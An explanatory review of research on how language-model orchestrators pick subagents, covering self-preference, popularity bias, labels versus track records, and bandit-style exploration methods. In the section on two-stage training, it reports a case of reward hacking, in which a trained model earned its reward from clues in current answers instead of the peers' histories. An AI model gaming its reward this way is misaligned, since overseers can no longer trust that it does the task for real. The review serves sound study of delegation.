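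One possible cause of family preference is how a model identifies itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers sometimes told GPT-4o that it was Gemini and a Gemini model that it was ChatGPT, then had them evaluate job candidates and software associated with one or the other. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher marks to the option that matched the identity in their instructions. AI judges show a related bias towards their own kind, but the models in this study are old and were evaluating options rather than delegating. If the same effect occurs in orchestrators, a harness could strengthen or weaken family preference through the identity it gives the orchestrator.

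### What training an orchestrator changes

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. Correct answers and respect for the user's preferences increased the reward, while cost and delay reduced it. The available models and their prices varied from task to task, so the orchestrator could not rely on one model.

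Before training, Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 an average of six times per task and all other models combined 2.4 times. After training, it made 1.6 calls to GPT-5, 1.7 to GPT-5-mini and 1.3 to Qwen3-32B. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 30.6% to 37.1%, and its average cost fell from 27.6 to 9.2 cents per question. In terms of the earlier calculations, training replaced a prior from general text with one that reflected the results of many delegations.

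The improvement did not depend only on memorised names. When Su and colleagues swapped in models that the orchestrator had never called in training, it scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best untrained orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 17.8%. It still had a description of each new model, written by another AI that had seen the model attempt ten sample tasks. Better choices of model may not explain the whole gain, because the trained orchestrator also searched a local document collection more than twice as often as before.

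An even spread of calls is not a goal in itself, so ToolOrchestra's lower cost and higher scores are better evidence of good choices than the balance of its calls. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator with a reward that included a bonus for making calls in parallel and for using several different tools. Such a bonus can keep an orchestrator from settling too early on one option, but it also rewards variety when one option is best.

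### Popularity and remembered names

Many available models are not famous, so an orchestrator may rely on signs of popularity instead. Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems*, using 26 image models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The orchestrator was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, running in a harness called JARVIS. By default, the model descriptions in JARVIS included the number of likes from Hugging Face users, a kind of rating.

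The orchestrator based most of its choices on how many likes a model had. For captioning images, it picked the same model, which had 219 likes, for all 1,000 prompts. It never chose a more accurate model that used about the same energy but had 44 likes. For answering questions about images, it again always picked one model, and it mentioned likes in 99% of its stated reasons. The harness may have contributed, since Smirnova and colleagues describe its default method as prioritising the most-liked models.

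Smirnova and colleagues then removed the likes and download counts from the descriptions. The orchestrator showed an equally strong preference for models it seemed to have learned about in training. For detecting objects in images, it chose DETR-ResNet-101 in 99.82% of cases. It explained that this model generally performs better than the smaller DETR-ResNet-50, a comparison that the description did not include. Finally, the researchers had a simple program, instead of the orchestrator, pick the model with the best measured accuracy within an energy limit.

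| Task | Score with likes shown | Score with likes removed | Best score when choosing by measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning images | 28.6 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Answering questions about images | 40.6 | 40.6 | 52.5 |
| Detecting objects | 65.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Generating images | 34.2 | 34.2 | 35.1 |

The scores use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row. In object detection, choosing by popularity scored about six points lower than choosing by measurement, while choosing by remembered name did almost as well as measurement. The orchestrator was comparing two versions of one design, and it was right that the larger version is more accurate. In answering questions about images, it had to compare different designs, and its choice scored about 12 points lower than the choice based on measurement. The orchestrator justified its choice by saying that the model was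 specially trained for the task, but so were several of the others.

The advantage of measurement may be somewhat smaller in practice. Smirnova and colleagues measured accuracy on the same datasets they used for the comparison, and each comparison used only 100 prompts. The gain in image generation also took more than twice the energy. But the program that used measurements made its choice in about 7 milliseconds, while the language model took 4.5 seconds.

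Popularity may influence newer models less. In 26 of the 42 categories in Parikh's survey, the brand that models most often recommended differed from the one they most often named. For running shoes, they most often named Nike but recommended Brooks. Yet models from different makers mostly recommended the same alternatives. If orchestrators also tend to pick the same subagents, replacing one orchestrator with another would do little to correct a bad choice.

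Better information can also weaken the effect of a name. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found that models almost always recommended well-known brands when products were otherwise identical. Once the products differed in quality, their specifications explained 82% of the variation in the models' choices. In DecisionBench, by contrast, orchestrators often ignored measured differences. This may be because product specifications are listed side by side, while an orchestrator has to work out which skill a job needs and then find the right figure for each subagent.

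If two subagents are equally good, choosing the familiar name does no harm, but an orchestrator that sees results only from the subagent it picks may not find out whether they are. *BiasBusters* (2025) reports that, among tools with equivalent functions, some models kept choosing one provider and others favoured the tools listed first. Shuffling the list would spread the work if an orchestrator favours early entries, but not if it favours a particular name.

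## When an agent's record contradicts its label, which one decides?

Once an orchestrator has seen its subagents work, it can judge them by their records as well as their labels. The two usually agree, and when they do, the orchestrator's choices don't show which one it follows. Researchers have therefore built cases in which the label and the record point to different agents, or in which either one contradicts the answer the orchestrator is given. A model that follows records in one kind of case may ignore them in another.

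### Label against record

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) had language models choose between a predictor labeled as an algorithm and one labeled as a human expert. Each prompt showed ten past predictions from the algorithm and ten from a professional such as a cardiologist, along with the actual outcomes. One of the two was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half of the prompts. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them to get the next case right. Eight models that were current in mid-2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, placed 9,600 of these bets across six subjects, including heart disease, student performance and reoffending.

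The record should have decided nearly all of these bets. Under the formula for combining a rating with observed results, a label can outweigh a lead of nine successes to five only if its advantage in rating, multiplied by its prior strength (the number of observed jobs it counts for), exceeds four. If each label counted for 20 jobs, algorithms would have to be rated more than 20 percentage points more accurate than experts for the label to outweigh the record.

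The models' stated opinions pointed the other way. Bo and colleagues also asked them, without any performance data, to rate their trust in experts and algorithms from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human experts higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The gap widened when the prompt called the algorithm an "LLM agent" and narrowed when it called it an "expert algorithm". Yet when the human also had the better record, the smaller models mostly bet on the algorithm. Bo and colleagues fitted a regression to the bets, and its coefficients imply these rates of correct bets on a typical subject:

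| Models | Correct when the algorithm was better | Correct when the human was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 78% | 31% |
| Larger, 2024 | 97% | 68% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 98% | 93% |
| Larger, January 2026 | over 99% | 96% |

The labels probably caused the gap. When Bo and colleagues presented both predictors as algorithms, named A and B, the 2024 models showed no overall preference for either.

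The lower two rows come from a rerun with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each of the same families. These models mostly followed the record, and their remaining preference for algorithms was statistically borderline (p = 0.06). Unlike the earlier models, they rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse when asked for their opinion. Stated trust did not match the bets in either year, so asking an orchestrator how much it trusts an agent is a poor way to predict how it will delegate.

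The rerun is reassuring only about cases where one agent's record is much better than the other's. The newer models treated a label as worth one or two extra successes, which would rarely have changed a bet when the records were nine successes to five. The same label could easily change the choice between two agents that had completed seven and eight jobs out of ten.

A label can also mark an agent as part of the orchestrator's own group, for example by showing that both have the same maker. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested such labels in a game where AI agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Each agent divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and an outsider. For one test, Chen wrote a history in which groups generally favoured their own members, but this group member had been stingy towards the deciding agent and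 this outsider had been generous. Of fifteen OpenAI models, the eleven stronger ones gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest gave more to their own group. GPT-6 Astra gave the outsider 7.5 points more on average.

In that test, the prompt hid the group labels when the models chose, although the history still contained them. When Chen displayed the labels again, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched to slightly favouring their own group. Repaying generosity is different from predicting who will do good work, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to delegation. But the switch suggests that a harness can weaken a record's influence just by printing a label next to it, at least for older, moderately capable models.

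### Recognising the better record and using it

A model that ignores a record may have misread it or read it correctly and given it no weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) distinguished between these possibilities using 500 invented scenarios and 13 models.

In one scenario, two sources disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt also describes eight earlier reports from each source, all later checked. One source was right seven times and the other four times. The model is asked which source has the better history. In a separate request, where it cannot see its earlier answer, it is asked where the binder is.

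Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two histories and left everything else the same. The history-swap effect is the resulting change in the model's choices. If the second source reports the lower cabinet, the effect is

P(model picks lower cabinet, second source has the better history) − P(model picks lower cabinet, second source has the worse history)

A model that always sides with the better history has an effect of 100 percentage points. A model whose choices don't depend on the histories has an effect of 0. These are the results for some of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

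| Model | Named the source with the better history | History-swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All seven models could tell which source was better, so misreading can't explain the differences between them. Qwen3.8-27B named the better source almost every time but never changed its answer in the 300 scenarios.

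A small effect may be reasonable, and Zhang and colleagues treat neither cabinet as the correct answer. With a uniform prior, histories of seven and four correct reports out of eight give estimated reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which favour the better source's answer by four to one. But the prompt also contains a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day. A model that assigns a probability above 80% to the binder having stayed there should choose that location, whichever source has the better history. The current reports also only partly identify the object, which is a reason to give both less weight.

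This defence does not work for every model. Qwen3.5-27B had a history-swap effect of only 0.7 points, but in a related test its choices shifted by 44 points when Zhang and colleagues changed the order of the paragraphs, which no belief about binders can justify. The defence is stronger for GPT-5.4. Its choices shifted by 14 points with paragraph order, and by 70 points depending on whether the reports went back to one original observation or two. The larger shift is reasonable because independent observations are a good reason to believe something.

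A large history-swap effect also doesn't prove that a model weighs evidence well. GPT-6 Sol followed the histories completely, but in one test independence moved it by less than one point, compared with 70 points for GPT-5.4. When the reports were arranged differently, independence moved GPT-6 Sol by 42 points.

Several models were also bad at recognising ties. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-6 Sol called their histories equal in 99% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 32% and GPT-5.4 in 4%, although GPT-5.4 recognised most ties when both had been right four times out of eight. An orchestrator with this fault could prefer one agent based on its record even when the two agents' records are equal.

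### Making the record count

Zhang and colleagues next tried to increase the influence of the histories by inserting text just before the question. They tested this with three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios. The table gives the history-swap effect in percentage points.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
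| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models more responsive, even though the prompt already contained them all. Arranging them as a ledger added little. The weighting rule had the biggest effect. It told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the current evidence, and when the events happened. It also told the model not to count repeated reports of one observation as separate evidence or base its decision on the order of the text.

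Qwen3.5-9B never responded to the histories, even with the rule, although the rule did make it more sensitive to whether reports were independent. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added exact counts of each source's correct reports. The counts raised the effect to more than 20 points in Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B but left it at zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

These results may help explain why orchestrators in DecisionBench often ignored the pass rates in their instructions. An orchestrator may read a lot of other text between seeing those figures and delegating. A harness could easily repeat the candidates' records just before the orchestrator chooses and add a sentence on how to weigh them. This would help only if the records are a good guide to the present job, because the added sentence makes a model rely more on them either way. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the models' choices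 changed, but those choices had no correct answer to score them against. When they added a trusted check that settled the question, all three models were right every time, with or without the extra text.

### Record against the answer at hand

An orchestrator that combines its subagents' work usually sees their current answers as well as their records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models use the current answers or the records. They used reinforcement learning to train two models of about three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, to answer mathematics and programming questions with the help of two peers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, both on the current question and on five earlier ones. The prompt showed the peers' earlier answers without marking which were correct, so the model had to work that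 out.

After training, Zhou and colleagues had the peer with the good record answer the current question wrongly and the peer with the bad record answer it correctly. A model that relied on records should have done much worse. When Qwen 2.5-3B was given the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% in mathematics and rose slightly in programming, from 86.5% to 89.2%. When it was given only their answers, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, which suggests that records had some influence when the reasoning was missing.

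Ignoring a peer's record makes sense for a model that can check the answers itself, but these models mostly couldn't. When both peers were wrong, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy in mathematics dropped to 48.7% with reasoning visible and 5.4% without it, compared with 64.9% when Zhou and colleagues trained it to work alone. With peers, it had learned to pick the more plausible of their answers.

The record could have helped a lot here. With a uniform prior, a peer that has been right five times out of five has an estimated reliability of 6/7, and one that has been wrong all five times has 1/7. If exactly one of them is right about the current question, the odds favour the better peer by 36 to 1. The odds should be less extreme if it is uncertain which earlier answers were correct, but a persuasive paragraph from the worse peer would still need to be strong evidence to outweigh the record.

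### Judging the agents before reading their answers

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, which gives the paper its name, has two stages. In the first, the model gets only the peers' past answers and summarises how reliable each peer is. In the second, it gets that summary, the current question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. A persuasive current answer therefore can't influence the judgement of who is reliable.

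The two stages also have separate rewards in training. The first stage earns one point for naming the reliable peer and nothing otherwise, and the second earns its reward for a correct final answer. These are Qwen 2.5-3B's results:

| Training method | Mathematics, answers only | Programming, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Programming, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 73.0% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
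| Two stages, reward for final answer only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, with reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% |

Without the split, the reward for naming the reliable peer lowered accuracy. In one-stage training with answers only, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 55.4% in programming. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. The reliable peer was always right about the current question too, so the model could earn the reward by looking for clues in the current answers, without using the history.

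Larger models could use the two stages without any training. Zhou and colleagues tested them with four peers, one arguing for the correct answer and three for wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.8% when it saw only the peers' current answers and reasoning, and 98.9% when it first had to name the most reliable peer based on their histories. GPT-5.2 improved from 82.2% to 87.8%.

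The benefit was smaller when the peers were four different models that were all trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each gained about one point on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0%, but the test had only 40 questions, so the drop was three answers.

For the frontier models, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from splitting the task, because the comparison runs contained no histories, and adding those alone could account for the improvement. Showing a frontier model the histories and current answers together would settle this, but Zhou and colleagues report that comparison only for small models.

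Relying on histories also lowers accuracy when a trusted agent fails. Zhou and colleagues repeated the flip test on MMLU-Pro with the two-stage method, and Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 98.9% to 65.6%, far below the 87.8% it scored without any histories. On these figures, using the histories raises overall accuracy as long as the most trusted peer is wrong, and another peer right, on fewer than a third of the questions. GPT-5-mini fell only from 90.0% to 83.3%, and it scored 84.4% without histories. It seems to have checked the answers more, so the histories helped and hurt it less. Mao and colleagues study a more dangerous form of this failure, in which an agent keeps its authority after the evidence has turned against it.

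### Different rivals

The betting experiment and the flip test seem to disagree about whether models use records. The models differ in size and age, but the record also competed with different information in each experiment. Bo and colleagues asked about a future case, so the models had only two labels and a list of predictions with their outcomes. Zhou and colleagues showed the model complete answers without marking the past ones right or wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the sources gave no reasons, but their histories competed with an earlier observation, the timing of events and even the order of the paragraphs. A model that consistently put an answer's content above a record, and a record above a label, would seem to use records in one experiment and ignore them in another.

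Content doesn't always beat a label, although that ordering would also predict that it does. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a language model scored strategies for a cybersecurity exercise. Labelling a weak strategy "optimal" raised its score by 1.68 points, and the weak strategy then often matched or beat the one that was actually best. Labelling the best strategy "poor" lowered its score by 0.44 points.

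The label may matter more when quality is hard to judge from the content. In the shop, a famous name would probably not outweigh a failed test of the discount code, but it could sway the orchestrator's view of how easy the code will be to maintain.

### A rating and a growing record

The more weight an orchestrator initially gives a subagent's rating, the more bad results it should take to outweigh that rating. Measuring this would require an experiment that varies both the stated rating and the amount of observed evidence while an orchestrator delegates real work. No published study appears to do so.

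Several papers come close to testing whether the label or the record decides. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) varies the stated accuracy of an advising model and compares the resulting changes in confidence with ideal Bayesian ones, but the adviser has no record. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) shows each peer's number of attempts and success rate, but no rating. *SODE* (2026) shows both a score and a history of past behaviour, but it calculates the score from that history, so the two can never disagree. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) varies the experience of peers that the choosing program starts with.

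Chen varied the amount of evidence from 0 to 20 rounds of play and found that models differ in how much they need. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra showed close to their full favouritism after watching groups favour their own for two rounds, while GPT-4.1 and o3 were still changing after ten or more. The group labels were arbitrary, so they gave no rating that the evidence could overturn.

The closest study is *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), which tested seven models on 324 scenarios. The prompt gives the probability that a partner is good at a job. In one scenario, that probability is 70% for each kind of work, and the model must get three jobs done, deciding each time whether to rely on the partner or pay for a safeguard. The model sees results along the way. Because every probability and cost is explicit, Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each step.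 GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 314 scenarios (96.9%), while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

The weaker models often adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In a scenario about contracts, the best policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and switch to one with performance incentives after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the incentive contract after a success and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. Both choices were more protective than the evidence justified.

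Wrong estimates explained only some of the models' mistakes. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact posterior probabilities, so they only had to choose an action. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. A harness that calculated the probabilities for an orchestrator would therefore not guarantee good delegation.

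Chu and Huang's models could also rely on the 70% because the rules of the scenario guaranteed it, whereas real ratings aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

A simple experiment could measure how much weight orchestrators give to a rating. Suppose an orchestrator can send repairs to an agent with a rating of 0.9 or to one whose reliability is known to be 0.75, and the highly rated agent succeeds on only three jobs in ten. By the formula, the estimate for the highly rated agent falls to 0.75 once the number of observed jobs reaches a third of the rating's prior strength. An orchestrator that switches only after 40 jobs is therefore giving the rating as much weight as 120 observed jobs. Repeating the test with ratings from the agent's maker, from customers and from an independent tester would show whether orchestrators give more weight to the ratings that deserve it.

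## Do orchestrators test unknown agents and revise after failures?

Because of selective feedback, an orchestrator's choice of subagent also determines what it can learn. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull can win money and also gives information about that machine only. In delegation, the machines are subagents, a pull is a job, and a payout is a job done correctly.

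Suppose agent A has a rating of 0.9 but really completes 70% of repairs, while agent B has no rating and really completes 85%. The orchestrator assumes 0.5 for B and always picks the agent with the higher current estimate. As results come in, A's estimate falls towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so B never gets a job. On average, the orchestrator completes 150 fewer repairs per 1,000 jobs than it would by using B. Giving A more work can't correct this, because it only improves the estimate of A, which is already almost exactly right.

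Selective feedback therefore corrects overestimates of agents better than underestimates. An overrated agent gets work, and its results bring the estimate down, but an underrated agent gets no work and so has no results that could raise its estimate.

Bad luck for A can lead the orchestrator to correct its mistake and try B, but only if A's rating has little weight. If the rating counts for 20 observed jobs, the chance that A's estimate ever falls to 0.5 is about one in a million. If the rating counts for a single job, the estimate drops below 0.5 as soon as A's failures outnumber its successes, and the chance of that ever happening is 3/7.

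### Two ways to keep exploring

The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, gives each agent a bonus for uncertainty. A common version picks the agent with the highest value of

observed success rate + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of jobs so far, n is the number this agent has done, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 1 and the orchestrator has assigned 100 jobs. A has completed 63 of 90, so its score is 0.70 + 0.23 = 0.93. B has been unlucky and completed only 5 of 10, but its score is 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so B gets the next job. If B kept succeeding only half the time, its score would fall below A's once it had done about 26 jobs in total. Since B's true success rate is 85%, its results would probably improve before then.

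If the observed success rates matched the true ones, UCB would give A about 120 of the first 1,000 jobs, and the regret would be about 18 successes instead of 150. This version of UCB ignores ratings and starts by trying every agent once, which wastes jobs when the list is long and most agents on it are bad.

Thompson sampling does use ratings. For each job, the orchestrator draws one random value from each agent's posterior distribution and picks the agent with the highest draw. If A's rating counts as much as 20 observed jobs and B has a uniform prior, B has a 10% chance of getting the first job. That chance rises as A's estimate falls, and B has a more than 95% chance of getting at least one of the first 20 jobs. Once B has a good record, its draws are nearly always higher than A's.

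The drawback is that a bad prior slows learning. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed a choice between two options with two possible accounts of how good they are. Let p be the prior probability of the true account and T the number of jobs. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to

√(T/p) when p is small, and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

Cutting p from 10% to 0.1% therefore makes the worst-case regret ten times larger.

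A poor prior can be slow to correct because the orchestrator sees results only from the agents it uses. In Liu and Li's hard case for a poor prior, one agent's reliability is known to be 0.5, and the other's is either slightly higher or slightly lower. Suppose it is higher, but the orchestrator gives that possibility a probability of 1%. Thompson sampling then gives the better agent only about one job in a hundred at first. The orchestrator learns nothing from the other 99, because they go to the agent whose reliability it already knows. If the prior probability were zero, no result could raise it. Liu and Li conclude that, in general, Thompson sampling can explore too little.

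Their formulas describe how regret grows but don't predict the loss in a particular case. In the example with A and B, Thompson sampling recovers quickly from A's inflated rating because B's uniform prior allows for the possibility that B is very good. An undeserved bad rating for B would do more harm if it were given as much weight as results from many jobs.

### Early lock-in

Older language models often behaved like the orchestrator that never tries B. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main problem, the best of five options succeeded 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best option after the early rounds in more than 60% of runs.

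The only setup that worked well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each option's results and room to reason before answering. The same setup failed without the summary. The gap between two options' success rates also matters. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, found that GPT-4 could compete with UCB and Thompson sampling when the gap was at least 40 percentage points, but struggled when it was 20.

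*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* applied the test to delegation. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each acted as an orchestrator that assigned simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Each model completed 30 runs of 50 questions. The prompt listed each peer's number of attempts and success rate, and included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

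All three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few questions and stay with it, whether or not it was the better one. In many runs, they chose the better peer almost 50 times or almost never. UCB usually gave the better peer most of the questions but still tried the other one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

This is good evidence of early lock-in but weak evidence that lock-in reduces accuracy much. Compared with sending all 50 questions to the better peer, sending them all to the worse one loses only five correct answers on average, and locking onto a peer at random loses 2.5. UCB would lose about two, because it would give the worse peer roughly 19 questions while learning. Chance alone typically changes the number of correct answers by three or four. Fifty questions are also too few to identify the better peer reliably, because an orchestrator that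 gave each peer 25 would see the better one ahead only about seven times in ten.

Lock-in does more harm when the peers' success rates differ more. The researchers also varied the first peer's success rate from 10% to 90%. When that peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, Qwen2.5-7B still frequently gave the first peer nearly all the questions, which loses almost 20 correct answers over 50 questions.

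Qwen2.5-7B could follow an exploration rule but was bad at the calculations it required. When its peers had success rates of 60% and 40%, it chose the worse peer for most of the last ten questions in 50% of runs with the usual prompt, in 23.3% when the prompt contained the UCB formula, and in none when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. The calculator also halved the regret, to almost the level of UCB running on its own. A harness that already logs results could supply such scores with almost no extra computation.

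### Newer models

Some newer models explore well when the options' names carry no meaning. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose among options worth 75, 50 and 25 points, and varied the options' names. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). The ranges cover three scenarios: a plain bandit problem, a farm and a clothing shop.

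| Model | Random characters as names | "Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest", used correctly | "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the options had random names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB. The test was easy because each option always gave the same reward, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

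When the options had meaningful names, Qwen3-32B mostly stopped exploring. It chose the option called "Highest" and, because even the worst option gave some reward, often never found out that others gave more. In the plain bandit scenario, correct names lowered its regret from 0.16 to 0.00, while swapped names raised it to 0.79. Relying on the names would lower regret on average only if they were correct at least four times in five.

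Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly ignored the rank words, but descriptions misled it more easily. In the clothing shop, when the names described clothes whose suitability it could guess from general knowledge, swapping the names raised its regret to 0.56. An orchestrator that isn't swayed by the name "best reviewer" might still be swayed by a plausible description of a subagent's strengths. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

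The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative. A reward of 25 points looks like a gain even when 75 is available, but a loss of 75 points is a reason to try something else. Showing a subagent's failures as losses might therefore make an orchestrator explore more, although this experiment did not involve delegation.

Other models explore too little or too much when results are noisy. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory that has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 protein variants. It can use each measurement to test a new variant or retest a promising one. On an artificial set of variants, simple scripted strategies used about 24% to 38% of their measurements for retests. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 94%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Claude Opus 4.7 75%. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often chose a winner it had measured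 only once. All five models ended with a worse variant than the simplest scripted strategy found.

The models that repeated too much seemed to run out of new variants. Giving them a list of untried variants reduced their repeats, while a summary of their measurements changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Running out of options is less likely in delegation because the orchestrator usually has a list of the available subagents. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the history in each prompt, so these results may understate what they could do in a fuller harness.

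*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they stated this intention did not correlate with how new or unusual their next choice was. An orchestrator's statement that it is exploring is therefore poor evidence that it is learning much about its subagents.

### Letting code choose the peer

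The remedy proposed in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* is Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), in which ordinary code decides which peer an agent consults. The code describes each possible consultation by a list of numbers x, which includes the peer's past success and how much its answer differs from the agent's own. It then picks the peer with the highest value of

θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

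The first term predicts how useful the peer will be, using weights θ learned from earlier consultations. The second is an uncertainty bonus like UCB's. The matrix A summarises the circumstances in which the agent has consulted this peer before, so the bonus is large when the current ones are unfamiliar. The constant α scales the bonus.

The researchers tested MACE on three benchmarks. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one of ten passages, only two of them relevant. For the mathematics benchmark Math500 and the science benchmark GPQA, the team was GPT-5 and three much weaker models. The agents learned on half of the questions. These are their average scores on the other half, with MACE's learned weights frozen:

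| How agents chose whom to consult | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 26.9% | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| The model's own choice, with a prompt to explore | 24.3% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| At random | 23.8% | 57.6% | 43.9% |
| Always the same neighbour | 24.7% | 54.2% | 45.2% |

Prompting alone was only slightly better than random choice here. During the learning half, it was worse than random choice on HotpotQA (22.6% versus 27.3%) and GPQA, but better on Math500. Describing the peers' statistics in words instead of numbers made almost no difference.

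The bonus accounts for much of MACE's advantage. Removing it during learning lowered the later HotpotQA score from 26.9% to 19.3%, which is worse than choosing at random. Without the bonus, the code settles on whichever peer looks good early, as the greedy orchestrator does.

The averages overstate the benefit to a strong orchestrator, because three of the four agents on Math500 and GPQA were weak models that gained a lot from consulting the right peer. When GPT-5 made its own choices in the learning half of GPQA, it consulted Qwen2.5-7B 294 times out of 297. Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate of the other three models before they consulted anyone, so this may not be lock-in. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on that half this way and 66.7% under MACE, a difference of one question in 99.

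With a team of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, MACE and the models' own choices had similar regret, although MACE's final accuracy was higher, at 76.5% against 72.2%. Exploration helps less when the available agents are about equally good. MACE also learned from scores based on the correct answers. An orchestrator could use test results instead, but it may have no such score for whether code is easy to maintain.

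### When is a test worth buying?

An orchestrator can also learn about a subagent by testing it. The value of a test is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss from later decisions, so a test has no value if no possible result would change a decision. A test is worth running only if its value exceeds that of the resources it uses.

Suppose the orchestrator knows that A completes 75% of repairs and has a uniform prior for B. A single trial repair has no value, because even a success would raise the estimate of B's success rate only to 0.67. Two successes would raise it to 0.75, which ties with A. Three successes would raise it to 0.80 and have a probability of 1/4, so a three-repair trial adds 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125 expected successes for each later job. During the trial, B would complete 0.75 fewer repairs than A on average, so the trial is worthwhile if more than 60 jobs remain.

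In 74 of Chu and Huang's 324 scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two collaborators before work began, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. Testing was the best choice in 42 of these and a waste in the other 32.

In another 15 scenarios, the model could learn from the work itself by choosing a first action that cost slightly more but gave more useful feedback.

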